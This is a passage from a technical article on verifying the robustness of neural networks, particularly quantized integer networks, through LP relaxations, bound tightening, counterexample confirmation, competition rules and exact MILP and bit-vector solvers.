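They tested these methods on the first 1,000 test images, excluding those the network misclassified. The table gives the number of images proved robust and the average time per image for three MNIST networks. Two are fully connected, one with 6 layers of 100 neurons and the other with 9 layers of 200, and the third is a large convolutional network trained for robustness. The last row gives the number of images on which their attack failed, which is the most that any sound method could prove robust.

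| Method | 6 × 100 | 9 × 200 | Large convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly) | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) |
| Triangle LP | 201 (50.5 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (24.9 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57.2 s) | 691 (16.3 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (136.7 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102.0 s) |
| Attack failed | 842 | 911 | 831 |

On the 9 × 200 network, the triangle LP took about 500 times as long as linear bounds and proved 48 more images robust. FastC2V proved 133 more than linear bounds, taking about a minute per image. For a large network without robust training, a designer should therefore try better inequalities in the fast method before computing every hidden range with an LP. On the robustly trained network, however, the LP proved 52 more images than FastC2V and took less than nine seconds longer per image.

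A multi-neuron relaxation instead encloses several neurons of a layer together. In the example, the pairs (y1, y2) fill the diamond |y1| + |y2| ≤ 1, so the verifier can add g1 + g2 ≤ 1 directly. The multi-neuron verifier kPoly proved 441 images robust on the 6 × 100 network and 506 on the 9 × 200 network, close to OptC2V's results. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues took the kPoly figures from its developers.

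*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations are also incomplete in general, even when they span several layers. However, every ReLU network has an equivalent network, computing the same function with a different arrangement of neurons, that a multi-neuron relaxation can bound exactly. No single-neuron relaxation can do this for every ReLU network. This result is theoretical, and a verifier for deployed code would also have to prove that the rearranged network is equivalent to the original.

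### Choosing which neurons get an LP

Most of the LP computation in these experiments comes from the hidden neurons. The triangle shrinks as l and u move closer together, so tighter ranges in early layers tighten the bounds in all later layers. Computing both limits exactly takes two LPs per neuron, and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that this scales badly to deep and large networks. The 9 × 200 network has 1,800 hidden neurons, so it would need 3,600 LPs per image.

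*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2019) reduces this number with progressive tightening. The verifier computes interval bounds first. If these show that a neuron is always on or always off, its ReLU is already linear and a tighter range would not simplify it. The verifier solves LPs only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined. It then passes the resulting ranges to an integer program, which represents each remaining unstable neuron exactly with an on/off variable.

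For example, suppose 1.75 − g1 − g2 in the real-valued example fed another ReLU instead of being the output. Interval bounds put it between −0.25 and 1.75, so the neuron appears unstable. The LP raises the lower bound to 0.25, so the neuron is always on and the integer program needs no variable for it.

Some of the remaining LPs are also unnecessary:

- In the first hidden layer, interval bounds are already exact when the perturbation set is a box.
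- If a neuron's interval is −5 to 0.1, the verifier should compute the upper limit first. If this is 0 or less, the neuron is always off and the lower limit does not matter.
- A solver that produces valid bounds as it runs can stop as soon as one of them settles the sign.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, measured how much the initial ranges affect the later integer program. They tested an MNIST network described as 3 × 50 with pixel changes of up to 0.03, and ran the exact solver only when the initial bounds failed to prove an image robust. The average time per image was 123 seconds with ranges from intervals, 35 seconds with LPs and 28 seconds with zonotopes, which track shared inputs without an LP solver. All three versions proved the same 85% of the images robust. LP ranges were well worth computing instead of interval ranges,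 but zonotopes gave most of the benefit in less time.

*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) examined the same effect on 1,080 trained networks. On problems solved both with and without LP tightening, the tighter ranges cut solving time to 57% of the original (geometric mean). They did not substantially increase the number of problems solved within the time limit.

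The verifier could instead compute the exact hidden ranges with integer programs. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) compared LP ranges with exact ones on 96 MNIST networks. The LP ranges were usually close to the exact ones and much faster to compute. In the worst case, on a network of 10 layers of 100 neurons, an LP limit was twice the exact one, and the relative error grew exponentially from layer to layer. In a verification problem with a one-hour limit, exact ranges led to the most problems solved to optimality, but LP ranges did better overall at getting within 1% of the optimum. On shallow networks, a crude bound that uses one limit for a whole layer worked about as well as either.

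Badilla and colleagues suggest crude bounds for the first layers, LPs for the middle and integer programs for the deepest, where LP ranges are loosest. RefineZono, the verifier by Singh and colleagues, uses the opposite order. On fully connected MNIST networks, it applies integer programs to layers 2 to 4 and LPs to the later ones, because an integer program for a deep neuron must include every layer before it. The orders probably differ because Badilla and colleagues allowed up to an hour for each bound, while RefineZono limits most solver calls to a second or less. With limits that short, integer programs are more useful in early layers, where the problems are smaller and any improvement also tightens the bounds in later layers.

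RefineZono begins with zonotope bounds and then selects neurons to refine. It excludes those that are always off and ranks the rest by the width of their range and the total size of their outgoing weights. The neurons with the highest combined rank get the full time limit. A second group gets half the average time the first group needed. If a solver runs out of time, RefineZono uses the best valid bound found so far, so a short limit makes the bounds less precise but still sound.

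On a 6 × 100 network with ordinary training, RefineZono proved 67% of the tested images, compared with 47% for linear bounds, but took 194 seconds per image instead of 0.2. It proved more images than linear bounds on six of ten networks and the same number on the other four, including a robustly trained network on which it took 381 seconds per image. Network size did not predict running time well. A robustly trained network of about 35,000 neurons took 193 seconds, while one of 3,604 neurons without such training took 748. The number of unstable neurons is a better basis for a time limit, and it is available as soon as the verifier has computed the fast bounds.

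There is little evidence for the ranking itself. When Singh and colleagues reversed it on the 9 × 200 network, the running time hardly changed and the verifier verified two fewer images out of at most 100.

### Slack for rounding and clipping

All of these results concern real-valued networks. For a quantized network, the LP also needs a variable v for each stored integer, and constraints that allow for the difference between v and the exact value y before rounding. If the hardware rounds once to the nearest integer, these are

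y − 1/2 ≤ v ≤ y + 1/2.

They hold for every tie rule. If the code rounds down instead, the constraints are y − 1 ≤ v ≤ y.

TensorFlow Lite's scheme rounds twice, so it needs more than half a step of slack. The first rounding error is at most 1/2, and dividing by 2^n reduces it to at most 1/2^(n+1), so the total slack is 1/2 + 1/2^(n+1). In the earlier case with n = 1, the exact value was 2.49 and the hardware produced 3. The difference of 0.51 violates the half-step constraints, so an LP that used them would be unsound. The correct slack is 0.75 in that case and about 0.53 for the multiplier 0.04, which is 0.64/2^4. The LP should also use the multiplier that the device stores, which may differ slightly from the intended fraction.

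The verifier should add the integer limits from interval propagation to the LP. It can then round the LP's limits on v inward. For example, if the LP gives an upper limit of 3.8 on v, the stored integer is at most 3.

Clipping at zero is a ReLU, so the triangle covers it. Clipping at the top needs a second, inverted triangle if the range crosses the upper limit. Suppose v lies between 200 and 300, and the hardware clips it at 255 to produce g. The constraints are g ≤ v, g ≤ 255 and g ≥ 200 + 0.55(v − 200). At v = 255 the hardware stores 255, but the LP allows any value down to 230.25, an error of almost 25 steps, compared with half a step from rounding. Neurons whose range crosses the upper limit are therefore good candidates for extra tightening.

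The example with c = 1.75 shows why the slack is necessary. The real-valued LP, like the linear bounds, proves a margin of 0.25, but the integer network's margin at (1, 0) is −0.25.

With the half-step slack, v1 + v2 can exceed y1 + y2, which equals x1, by 1, so v1 + v2 is at most 2. The slack alone puts each v between −1.5 and 1.5, so the upper line of the triangle is g ≤ (v + 1.5)/2 and the bound on g1 + g2 is 2.5. Interval propagation on the integer network narrows each v to between −1 and 1, which changes the upper line to g ≤ (v + 1)/2 and lowers the bound to 2. The relaxed margin is −0.25, so the verdict is "unknown".

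The sound LP also gives a better candidate than the real-valued LP. Reaching 2 requires v1 and v2 to both equal 1, so y1 and y2 must both be at least 1/2, which is true only for the input (1, 0). The real-valued LP had an edge of solutions, and a simplex solver would have returned one of its ends, where the integer network answers correctly.

Separate constraints for rounding and the ReLU are still looser than necessary. At y = −1 they let g rise to 1/4, although the network always produces 0 there. Debbas and colleagues exclude this by drawing a single strip around rounding and clipping together. They tighten the strip with up to four linear constraints per neuron, and in theory the full set can describe the smallest convex region around the staircase. In practice they recommend keeping only two, which hold g between its rounded lower and upper limits. The full set narrowed the final bounds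 by less than 0.6%, and leaving out the extra constraints cut running time by 35% to 46%. In the example, the strip with these two limits also gives a bound of 2, reached only at (1, 0).

Their tests on the ACAS Xu networks bounded the quantization error, not the margin. Adding the LP to a relaxation that already included rounding made the bounds 36% to 39% narrower than with plain zonotopes at every radius tested, but raised the average time from 2 to 382 milliseconds. Each LP had a time limit of two seconds, after which the verifier used the plain zonotope bound.

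## Confirming a candidate counterexample on the exact quantized network

When a relaxation fails to prove robustness, its solution contains an input at which the relaxed margin is zero or less. The solver works with real numbers but the device accepts only integers, so the verifier must first convert this candidate to integers. It can then test the candidate with a single run of the deployed network, which takes far less time than another attempt at a proof. If the network gives a wrong answer, the counterexample is confirmed.

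### From candidate to witness

The first input to test is the unperturbed one. It belongs to the perturbation set, so if the quantized network already misclassifies it, the property is violated and there is nothing left to search for. After that, the verifier takes each candidate through five steps:

1. Move the candidate to the deployed input grid, the set of integer inputs that the device can receive.
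2. Check that the resulting integers are still in the perturbation set.
3. Run them with bit-exact evaluation, which uses the same integer operations, rounding and clipping as the device.
4. Choose the predicted class with the deployed tie rule.
5. If the class is wrong, store the input and the integer outputs as a witness.

The verifier must first undo any scaling the model applies to its inputs. Suppose the model expects pixel values scaled from 0–255 to between −1 and 1. A solver value of 0.3037 then corresponds to a pixel value of 166.2, and the nearest value a camera can produce is 166. The verifier should pass 166 through the device's own preprocessing, because converting 0.3037 directly to an input integer may give one that no pixel value produces.

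Rounding to the grid can also push a candidate out of the perturbation set. LP solutions often lie at a corner of the set, where many inputs are exactly at their limits. In the earlier case with a step of 0.1 and a limit of 0.25, rounding up would move an input at its limit to the third step, 0.3, which is outside the set. When the set is a box, the verifier can move each such input back to the last grid value inside its range.

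Sets that limit the total change need a separate check because rounding can break the limit. If three inputs each move by 0.6 steps, the total is 1.8, which satisfies a limit of 2. Rounding each move to a whole step raises the total to 3. The verifier has to recompute the total from the integers and undo some of the moves if it is too large. The adjusted input may be some way from the solver's solution, but the result is still valid because the verifier runs the exact network on the adjusted input and doesn't use the relaxed margin.

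Each LP covers one rival, but the confirmation run produces every score, so the verifier should check all the rivals. A candidate found for one rival may be a counterexample for another.

In the two-input example with c = 2, the integer margin at (1, 0) is 0, so whether that candidate is a counterexample or spurious depends only on the tie rule.

A useful witness also specifies the model file, the version of the inference code, the hardware and the preprocessing, so that others can repeat the run. Whether the counterexample is valid on another machine depends on the result of the new run. The stored outputs are still worth keeping for comparison, because integer outputs should match exactly. A difference of even one unit means that the two machines perform different arithmetic.

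### The example at c = 1.25

With c = 1.25, the real-valued LP gives a minimum margin of −0.25, and every point on the edge x1 = 1 attains it. The table gives the true margins at the nine grid inputs for the real-valued network and for two versions of the integer network.

| Inputs | Real-valued | Integer, ties upward | Integer, ties to even |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1), (0, 0) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
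| (0, −1), (0, 1) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| (1, −1), (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1.25 |

If the solver returns (1, 1), the candidate is spurious, because the deployed network rounds ties upward and has a margin of 0.25 there. But one step away, at (1, 0), the margin is −0.75 and the network misclassifies the input. A verifier that took the rejection of (1, 1) as evidence of robustness would give the wrong verdict.

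The solver may also return a point between the corners. The candidate (1, 0.4) rounds to (1, 0), which confirms the violation, while (1, 0.6) rounds to (1, 1), which does not. The relaxed margin is the same at both candidates, so the verifier cannot use it to choose between them.

Testing the candidate on the real-valued model would be worse still. That model has a margin of 0.25 at (1, 0), so the verifier would discard the only input on which the device fails. Conversely, if the device rounds ties to the nearest even integer, all nine inputs have a margin of at least 0.25 and the network is robust, but a simulator that rounds ties upward would still report a violation.

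### After a rejection

A rejected candidate shows only that the network's output is correct on one input, so the verdict stays "unknown". The verifier can still use the candidate as a starting point for further search and as evidence of where the relaxation is loose.

The simplest next step is to test neighbouring grid points. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has at most 1,568 neighbours that differ from it by one step in one pixel, few enough to run as a batch. In the example, this finds (1, 0) from (1, 1). The verifier can also use the LP solver to find a second solution with the same relaxed margin, then test points between the two. In the example, the midpoint of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is again (1, 0).

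A local search goes further by moving repeatedly toward a lower margin. VeriNet, a verifier from Imperial College London, starts a gradient-based search from the candidate that its LP returns. On an integer network, rounding produces flat steps where the gradient is zero, so the search needs an approximate gradient. A common approximation ignores the rounding, but the search must still include it when evaluating each point.

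This approximation can miss counterexamples that depend on rounding. In the example, the real-valued margin is 0.25 along the whole edge x1 = 1. Its slope along that edge is therefore zero, so the gradient search fails to move from (1, 1) toward (1, 0), while the neighbour test succeeds. The gradient is more useful in large networks, where a counterexample may require changing hundreds of pixels at once and one-step tests cannot cover all the combinations.

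If the search finds nothing, the verifier can refine the relaxation. It compares the hidden values in the LP solution with those from the run on the same input, allowing for any difference in scale. In the earlier LP solution at (1, 1), only g2 differs from the network's value, so the verifier should split the second neuron first, into cases where its ReLU is off and on. Neurify, a verifier for real-valued networks, handles spurious candidates similarly. It ranks neurons with loose relaxations by their estimated influence on the output and splits the most influential.

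In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2020) merge neurons and verify the resulting smaller network, whose output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output stays within an upper limit, so does the original's. If the solver finds a counterexample that doesn't exceed the limit on the original network, they use it to choose which merged neurons to separate, and then try again. For a quantized network, the merging would also have to account for rounding and clipping.

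Refining the relaxation after a harmless rejection can produce a false proof of robustness if the relaxation models the real-valued network rather than the quantized one. In the example, splitting both neurons makes the real-valued LP exact, and its minimum margin rises to 0.25. The verifier would then report "robust", which holds for the real-valued network but not for the device. It should refine only a relaxation that includes slack for rounding. In this example, that relaxation gives the actual counterexample, (1, 0), as its first candidate.

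The verifier can also split the inputs by the value of x2 and use integer interval bounds on each part. When x2 = 1, y1 lies between 0 and 1 and y2 between −1 and 0, so g1 + g2 is at most 1 and the margin is at least 0.25. The same holds when x2 = −1. Two interval checks therefore prove six inputs safe, and running the three inputs with x2 = 0 finds the counterexample.

The last option is to exclude the rejected point and solve again. Adding x1 + x2 ≤ 1 removes (1, 1) and keeps the other eight inputs. If the solver next returns (1, −1), adding x1 − x2 ≤ 1 removes that too. With the same upper lines for the ReLUs, the only remaining optimum is (1, 0). One inequality is enough to remove each of these points because both are corners of the square. If a point is in the middle of a box, no single linear inequality removes it and keeps all the inputs around it, so the verifier has to split the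 box.

A perturbation set with 3^784 members is too large to exclude one point at a time. Instead, the verifier can run interval bounds on a small box around the rejected point and, if they prove the box safe, exclude every input in it. The verifier can use the margin from the rejected run to choose the box's size, since a large margin usually allows a larger box.

### How often the two networks disagree

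The disagreement built into the two-input network also occurs in trained networks. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) compares a real-valued MNIST classifier, which has two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, with five quantized versions of it. Each pixel could change by one step in 200 test images and by two steps in another 100.

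Giacobbe and colleagues used Reluplex, a complete verifier, for the real-valued network and their own bit-exact solver for the quantized ones. The bit-exact solver took a median of 18 minutes per image at 6 bits and almost nine hours at 10 bits. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, which left 244 for the comparison. The counts below come from the percentages they report.

| Bits | Robust in both | Robust only as real-valued | Robust only when quantized | Vulnerable in both | Of these, attack fails on quantized network |
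|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 162 | 61 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| 7 | 207 | 16 | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| 8 | 216 | 7 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 9 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 4 |

Quantization did not reliably preserve either robustness or vulnerability. A robustness proof for the real-valued network would have been wrong about the quantized network for 61 images at 6 bits and seven at 8 bits. For a few images, the real-valued network was vulnerable but the quantized network was robust.

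A careful verifier would face less danger than the count of 61 images implies. The 6-bit network's accuracy was only 73.4%, so it misclassified about 65 of the 244 images without any perturbation. Judging by the totals, Giacobbe and colleagues appear to count such images as vulnerable. If so, at least 52 of the 61 were already misclassified, and running the network on the unperturbed images would have exposed them. The remaining cases need a proof about the integer network or a search on it.

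The last column shows why the verifier must re-run a counterexample even when both networks are known to be vulnerable. On the 10-bit network, four of the 20 attacks found on the real-valued network did not work. Giacobbe and colleagues infer that attacks must be more precisely targeted as the number of bits rises, but one failure in 13 attacks at 6 bits and four in 20 at 10 bits are too few to establish a trend.

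Adding bits can move a quantized network further from its real-valued behaviour. In an example from the same work, the value 5/16 becomes 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 when rounded to one, two and three binary places. If the classifier's answer changes at 0.3, only the two-place version gives a different answer from the original. Some test images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10 bits. A team that ships the same classifier at several precisions therefore has to verify each version.

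The effect also may not show up in test error. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a second network to predict students' mathematics scores, then computed an upper limit on how far its predictions could differ for two students who differed only in gender. The limit was 15 points at 9 and 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout.

The experiment also tested a gradient attack that worked directly on the quantized networks. It missed four of the 33 vulnerable images at 7 bits and none of the 21 at 10 bits. A local search from a rejected candidate is therefore likely to find many violations, but at low precision, failing to find one is weak evidence that none exist.

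### When the simulator and the device disagree

Many verifiers run candidates on a desktop simulator of the device. The result is useful only if the simulator performs the same arithmetic as the device, and small differences are easy to introduce.

Rounding is a common source of error. Giacobbe and colleagues define their rescaling step as rounding toward zero, but the formula they give to the solver uses an arithmetic right shift, which rounds down. The two agree on positive numbers but can differ on negative ones. If the weighted sum is −3 and the shift is one place, the exact result is −1.5, which becomes −1 when rounded toward zero and −2 when rounded down. Their network adds the bias after this step, so the ReLU does not always remove the difference. With a bias of 2, the neuron outputs 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Tests that produce only positive sums would not reveal the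 difference.

The accumulator may be narrower on the device. Giacobbe and colleagues use 2B + log2 k bits for a sum of k products of B-bit numbers, which is enough to prevent overflow. For 784 products of 8-bit numbers this is 26 bits, so a 32-bit accumulator is safe. A 16-bit signed accumulator can hold at most 32,767, but three products of 127 × 127 sum to 48,387. Some hardware would wrap this sum to −17,149, and some would cap it at 32,767.

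Stopping at the limit also makes the result depend on the order of the additions. Suppose the device adds 16,129 three times and then subtracts it once. The sum stops at 32,767 on the third addition and ends at 16,638. If the device subtracts before the third addition, the sum never reaches the limit and ends at the correct value of 32,258. A simulator for such hardware must use the device's order of operations as well as its accumulator width.

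Inference software often fuses layers, combining several operations into one and rounding only at the end. Suppose a layer produces 1.4 and the next operation multiplies by 3. A simulator that rounds after each operation gets 1 and then 3, while the fused version computes 4.2 and rounds to 4. Fusion can also change the stored weights, since the software may merge a scaling factor into them before quantizing them. The verifier should read the weights and the list of operations from the compiled model deployed on the device, because both may differ in the training model.

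The simulator and the device can preprocess the same image differently. If the simulator divides pixel values by 255 and the device divides them by 256, which needs only a bit shift, a pixel value of 200 becomes 0.784 in the simulator and 0.781 on the device. On an input grid with steps of 1/127, these round to 100 and 99 steps. Differences in image resizing or colour channel order can change the input much more.

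Comparing the stored integers layer by layer and examining the first layer where they differ usually locates the cause. The device's output determines whether the candidate is a real counterexample. If the verifier based its bounds on the same faulty arithmetic as the simulator, its earlier proofs of robustness may not hold for the device.

### How the competition checks counterexamples

Floating-point networks have a similar problem, and the annual verification competition has changed its rules to deal with it. In 2025 the organisers recomputed every output because, according to Kaulen and colleagues, some tools had omitted the output and others had reported one that differed from the onnxruntime result.

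Running the inputs again did not settle every case, because floating-point rounding differed between machines and the organisers found inputs that violated the property on one machine but satisfied it on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that also accepted counterexamples that came within 0.000001 of violating the property. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the choice only swapped fifth and sixth place.

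The tolerance had a much larger effect on individual verdicts. In the regular track, the number of results marked incorrect or lacking a counterexample rose by 433, from 62 without the tolerance to 495 with it. The tools' counts of successful proofs fell by the same amount, and SobolBox alone accounted for 382 of the lost proofs. These proofs were probably lost because near misses from other tools now counted as valid counterexamples and contradicted them.

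The tolerance creates this conflict because it changes the property. Suppose a property forbids outputs of 1 or more, and the network's largest possible output is 0.9999995. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.000001 the input that produces this output counts as a counterexample, so a tool that correctly proves the property receives a penalty.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a stricter procedure. The input must satisfy the original limits exactly. The organisers run it on a processor with a fixed version of onnxruntime, and the result falls into one of three groups:

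- If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct. It earns full points and can prove another tool's "robust" verdict wrong.
- If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but its counterexample cannot be used against another tool.
- Any other counterexample is incorrect.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Fixing the software version and hardware type makes the competition's results repeatable, but the reference run still uses floating-point arithmetic, so another program may give a different answer for an input very close to the boundary.

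A verifier for integer networks can adopt the exact input check and the fixed reference program and omit the middle group. Integer scores differ by whole steps, so a tolerance smaller than one step could only change how the check treats ties, which the deployed tie rule already decides. The reference program should be the device's own inference code. Onnxruntime is a suitable reference only if the device runs it or if its integer results match the device's exactly.

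### Stating the number type in the property

The file that states the property can also specify what kind of numbers the verifier must work with. The first version of VNN-LIB, the format the competition uses, had no way to do this. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a version with explicit types and separate rules for floating-point and approximate real-valued queries.

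*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) requires every input and output to have a declared type, such as float32 or int32, that matches the type in the network file. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and the standard does not convert between types even when the conversion would be lossless. A constant must also fit the type, so 0.5 would presumably be valid as a float32 but not as an int32.

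For a network with integer inputs, these rules require the author to write the perturbation limits in the property file as whole steps. With a step of 0.1, the limit of 0.25 becomes two steps. Anyone who reads the file can then check the conversion, which a tool might otherwise do without showing it.

The standard also has a type called real, which must apply to every variable or to none. It lets the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers, even though the answer may be wrong for the network that actually runs. Roy and colleagues include it because many existing tools work this way, and excluding them would be impractical. A property for a quantized network should not use this type.

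Declaring an integer type does not specify how the network rounds. VNN-LIB takes the meaning of each operation from ONNX, the format of the network file, but ONNX does not formally define its operations. A working group has been preparing a formal definition for part of the format since 2024 but had announced no release date by 2026. Roy and colleagues stress that a verification record needs the versions of both VNN-LIB and ONNX. If the device runs other software, the record also needs that software's version and rounding rules.

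A counterexample in VNN-LIB 2.0 consists only of input values, which fits the competition's practice of recomputing the outputs. In 2026, every benchmark in the competition's regular track had a version in the new format, but tools still fell back to the old format when they encountered a construct they did not recognise. The old files have no number types, so they don't specify which arithmetic a tool's verdict should cover.

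## Deciding what remains: splitting and exact solvers

A complete search settles the problems that the relaxations and attacks leave open. It splits each problem into smaller cases and stops when it has proved every case safe or found a real counterexample. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so the search depends heavily on the bounds from earlier stages.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound first computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the case is finished. If not, the verifier splits the case in two and bounds each part. It can also run the deployed network on every candidate counterexample found while computing the bounds, and one confirmed counterexample ends the whole search.

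In a real-valued network, the verifier usually splits on an unstable neuron. One part adds the constraint y ≤ 0, so the neuron outputs 0, and the other adds y ≥ 0, so it outputs y. The ReLU is linear in both parts and no longer needs a triangle relaxation. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the linear program describes the network exactly, so the search always ends. With k unstable neurons, there are at most 2^k final cases. Twenty unstable neurons give at most about a million cases, but if tighter bounds show that ten of them are stable, the maximum falls to 1,024.

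The two-input example with c = 1.25 needs only three cases. The triangle LP on the whole square gives a margin of −0.25, so the verifier splits the first neuron:

- If y1 ≤ 0, then g1 = 0. The upper line for the second neuron gives g2 ≤ (y2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1, so g1 + g2 is at most 1.
- If y1 ≥ 0, the LP still allows g1 + g2 = 1.5 at the input (1, 1), so the verifier also splits the second neuron.
- If y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0, then g1 + g2 = y1 + y2 = x1, which is at most 1.
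- If y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≤ 0, then g2 = 0 and g1 = y1, which is at most 1.

The margin is therefore at least 0.25 on the whole square, so the real-valued network is robust. The verifier did not need to split the second neuron where y1 ≤ 0, because the bound there was already good enough.

The verifier can also split the range of an input. If it halves the range of x1 whenever the linear bounds fail, it proves the example with three boxes: x1 from −1 to 0, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. Their margins are at least 0.58, 0.35 and 0.05. Halving the range of x2 instead takes four boxes, because the bound is weakest near x1 = 1 and splitting x2 does not isolate that edge. Input splitting works best with few inputs. A 784-pixel image has too many ranges to halve, and halving one barely changes the bounds.

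Input splitting may never finish on real-valued inputs if the smallest margin is exactly zero, but it always finishes on integer inputs. For example, a range from 0 to 7 splits into 0 to 3 and 4 to 7. After enough splits, each box holds one input, on which integer interval bounds equal the network's output. In the worst case, the search runs the network on every input.

Splitting on the sign of a neuron is not enough for an integer network. If y1 is positive, the output is still a rounded value, so the relation between y1 and g1 is still a staircase. The verifier has to split on the rounded value v, for example into v ≤ 0 and v ≥ 1, and a neuron with 256 possible outputs may need many such splits. In the integer version of the example, two splits are enough:

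- If v1 ≤ 0, then g1 = 0 and g2 is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.25.
- If v1 ≥ 1 and v2 ≤ 0, then g1 is at most 1 and g2 = 0, so the margin is again at least 0.25.
- If v1 ≥ 1 and v2 ≥ 1, the only possible input is (1, 0), where the margin is −0.75.

The search has the same shape as the proof for the real-valued network, but its last case contains the counterexample.

### A binary variable for each ReLU

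A general-purpose solver can do the splitting if the verifier writes the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with y between l and u, the verifier adds a variable a that is either 0 or 1, with the constraints

g ≥ 0, g ≥ y, g ≤ ua and g ≤ y − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the constraints force g = y and y ≥ 0. If a = 0, they force g = 0 and y ≤ 0. The program is therefore exact, and it needs binary variables only for unstable neurons, one for each. This is why progressive tightening spends time on LPs before the integer program starts.

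The solver begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The largest g that the last two constraints then allow is the one at which they are equal, which happens when a = (y − l)/(u − l). Substituting this gives

g ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),

the upper line of the triangle. The integer program thus starts from the triangle relaxation and improves on it by fixing binary variables.

Loose limits make this starting point worse. At y = 0 the network outputs 0, but the relaxation allows g = 1/2 when the limits are −1 and 1, and g = 5 when they are −10 and 10. With the looser limits, the example's first bound on the margin is −9.25 instead of −0.25. The case y1 ≤ 0 also fails, with a bound of −4.25, so the solver needs four final cases instead of three. In a large network, this can multiply the cases at every level of the search.

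Many encodings replace l and u with −M and M, where M is a very large number. This is correct in exact arithmetic but risky in a solver that uses floating point. If the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as 0 and M is 1,000,000, the constraint g ≤ Ma lets a neuron that is supposedly off output up to 10. Limits that are too tight are worse, because they remove inputs from the search. If u were 0.4 in the example, no solution could include the input (1, 0), where y1 is 0.5, and the solver could report "robust" without considering it.

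### Bit-vector solvers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical formula has a solution under the rules for the type of values it contains. For a quantized network, these values can be bit-vectors, which are fixed-width integers that follow processor arithmetic. The verifier builds a formula whose solutions are the inputs in the perturbation set that the network misclassifies. The solver either finds such an input or proves that none exists, usually by translating every operation into logic gates and passing the result to a solver for Boolean formulas.

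Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, encode each layer in three steps. They sum the products and the bias exactly, round the sum down by shifting it k places to the right, and clip the result to between 0 and 2^N − 1 with a pair of if-then-else expressions. A designer can adapt this encoding to most hardware, because bit-vectors can also express two successive roundings, other tie rules and an accumulator that wraps round.

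Their work improves the encoding by Giacobbe and colleagues in three ways. It omits the branches of a clip that interval bounds rule out. It also uses those bounds to set the width of each variable. The general rule would give 23 bits to a sum of 784 products of 6-bit numbers, but ten bits are enough if interval bounds put the sum between −100 and 300. Finally, the encoding reuses multiplications. For example, if it has already computed 3x, it gets 6x by shifting that result one place.

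Anyone who implements the first improvement should derive the conditions again, because Henzinger and colleagues swap the lower and upper bounds in their printed list of cases. A neuron needs no clipping if its lower bound is at least 0 and its upper bound is at most 2^N − 1. Under the printed condition, a neuron that ranges from −5 to 5 would pass its value on unclipped, and the encoding would no longer match the network.

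They tested the method on 6-bit classifiers with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and ten outputs. On MNIST it decided 99 of 99 images when each pixel could change by one step, 94 of 99 at two steps, 71 of 96 at three and 54 of 97 at four. The older encoding, with the same Boolean solver, decided 92, 20, 2 and 1. The median time per decided image was 5 seconds for the new method and 2,798 seconds for the old one, although the old one's median covers fewer images.

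Almost all of the gain came from the interval bounds. With every improvement enabled, the method decided 318 of the 391 images. Without the simplified clips it decided 88, and without any interval analysis it decided 107. Removing the narrower variables or the shared multiplications lowered the total by only two or three images. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that these two improvements tie variables together in ways that hamper the solver's quick initial search.

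### Integer linear programs

Two groups showed in 2022 that methods based on linear programming need not be extremely inefficient for quantized networks. Henzinger and colleagues had expected them to be, because rounding turns each activation into a staircase with exponentially many steps.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, write the whole network as an integer linear program. They give each neuron one binary variable for every value it can output. For a neuron that outputs 0, 1, 2 or 3, the constraints are

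- p0 + p1 + p2 + p3 = 1,
- g = p1 + 2p2 + 3p3,
- y < 0.5p0 + 1.5p1 + 2.5p2 + Mp3,
- y ≥ −Mp0 + 0.5p1 + 1.5p2 + 2.5p3.

Exactly one p equals 1, and it selects both the output and the range of y that rounds to it. The lowest range extends down to −M and the highest up to M, so the same constraints also describe the clipping. At y = 0.5 only p1 can be 1, so ties round upward.

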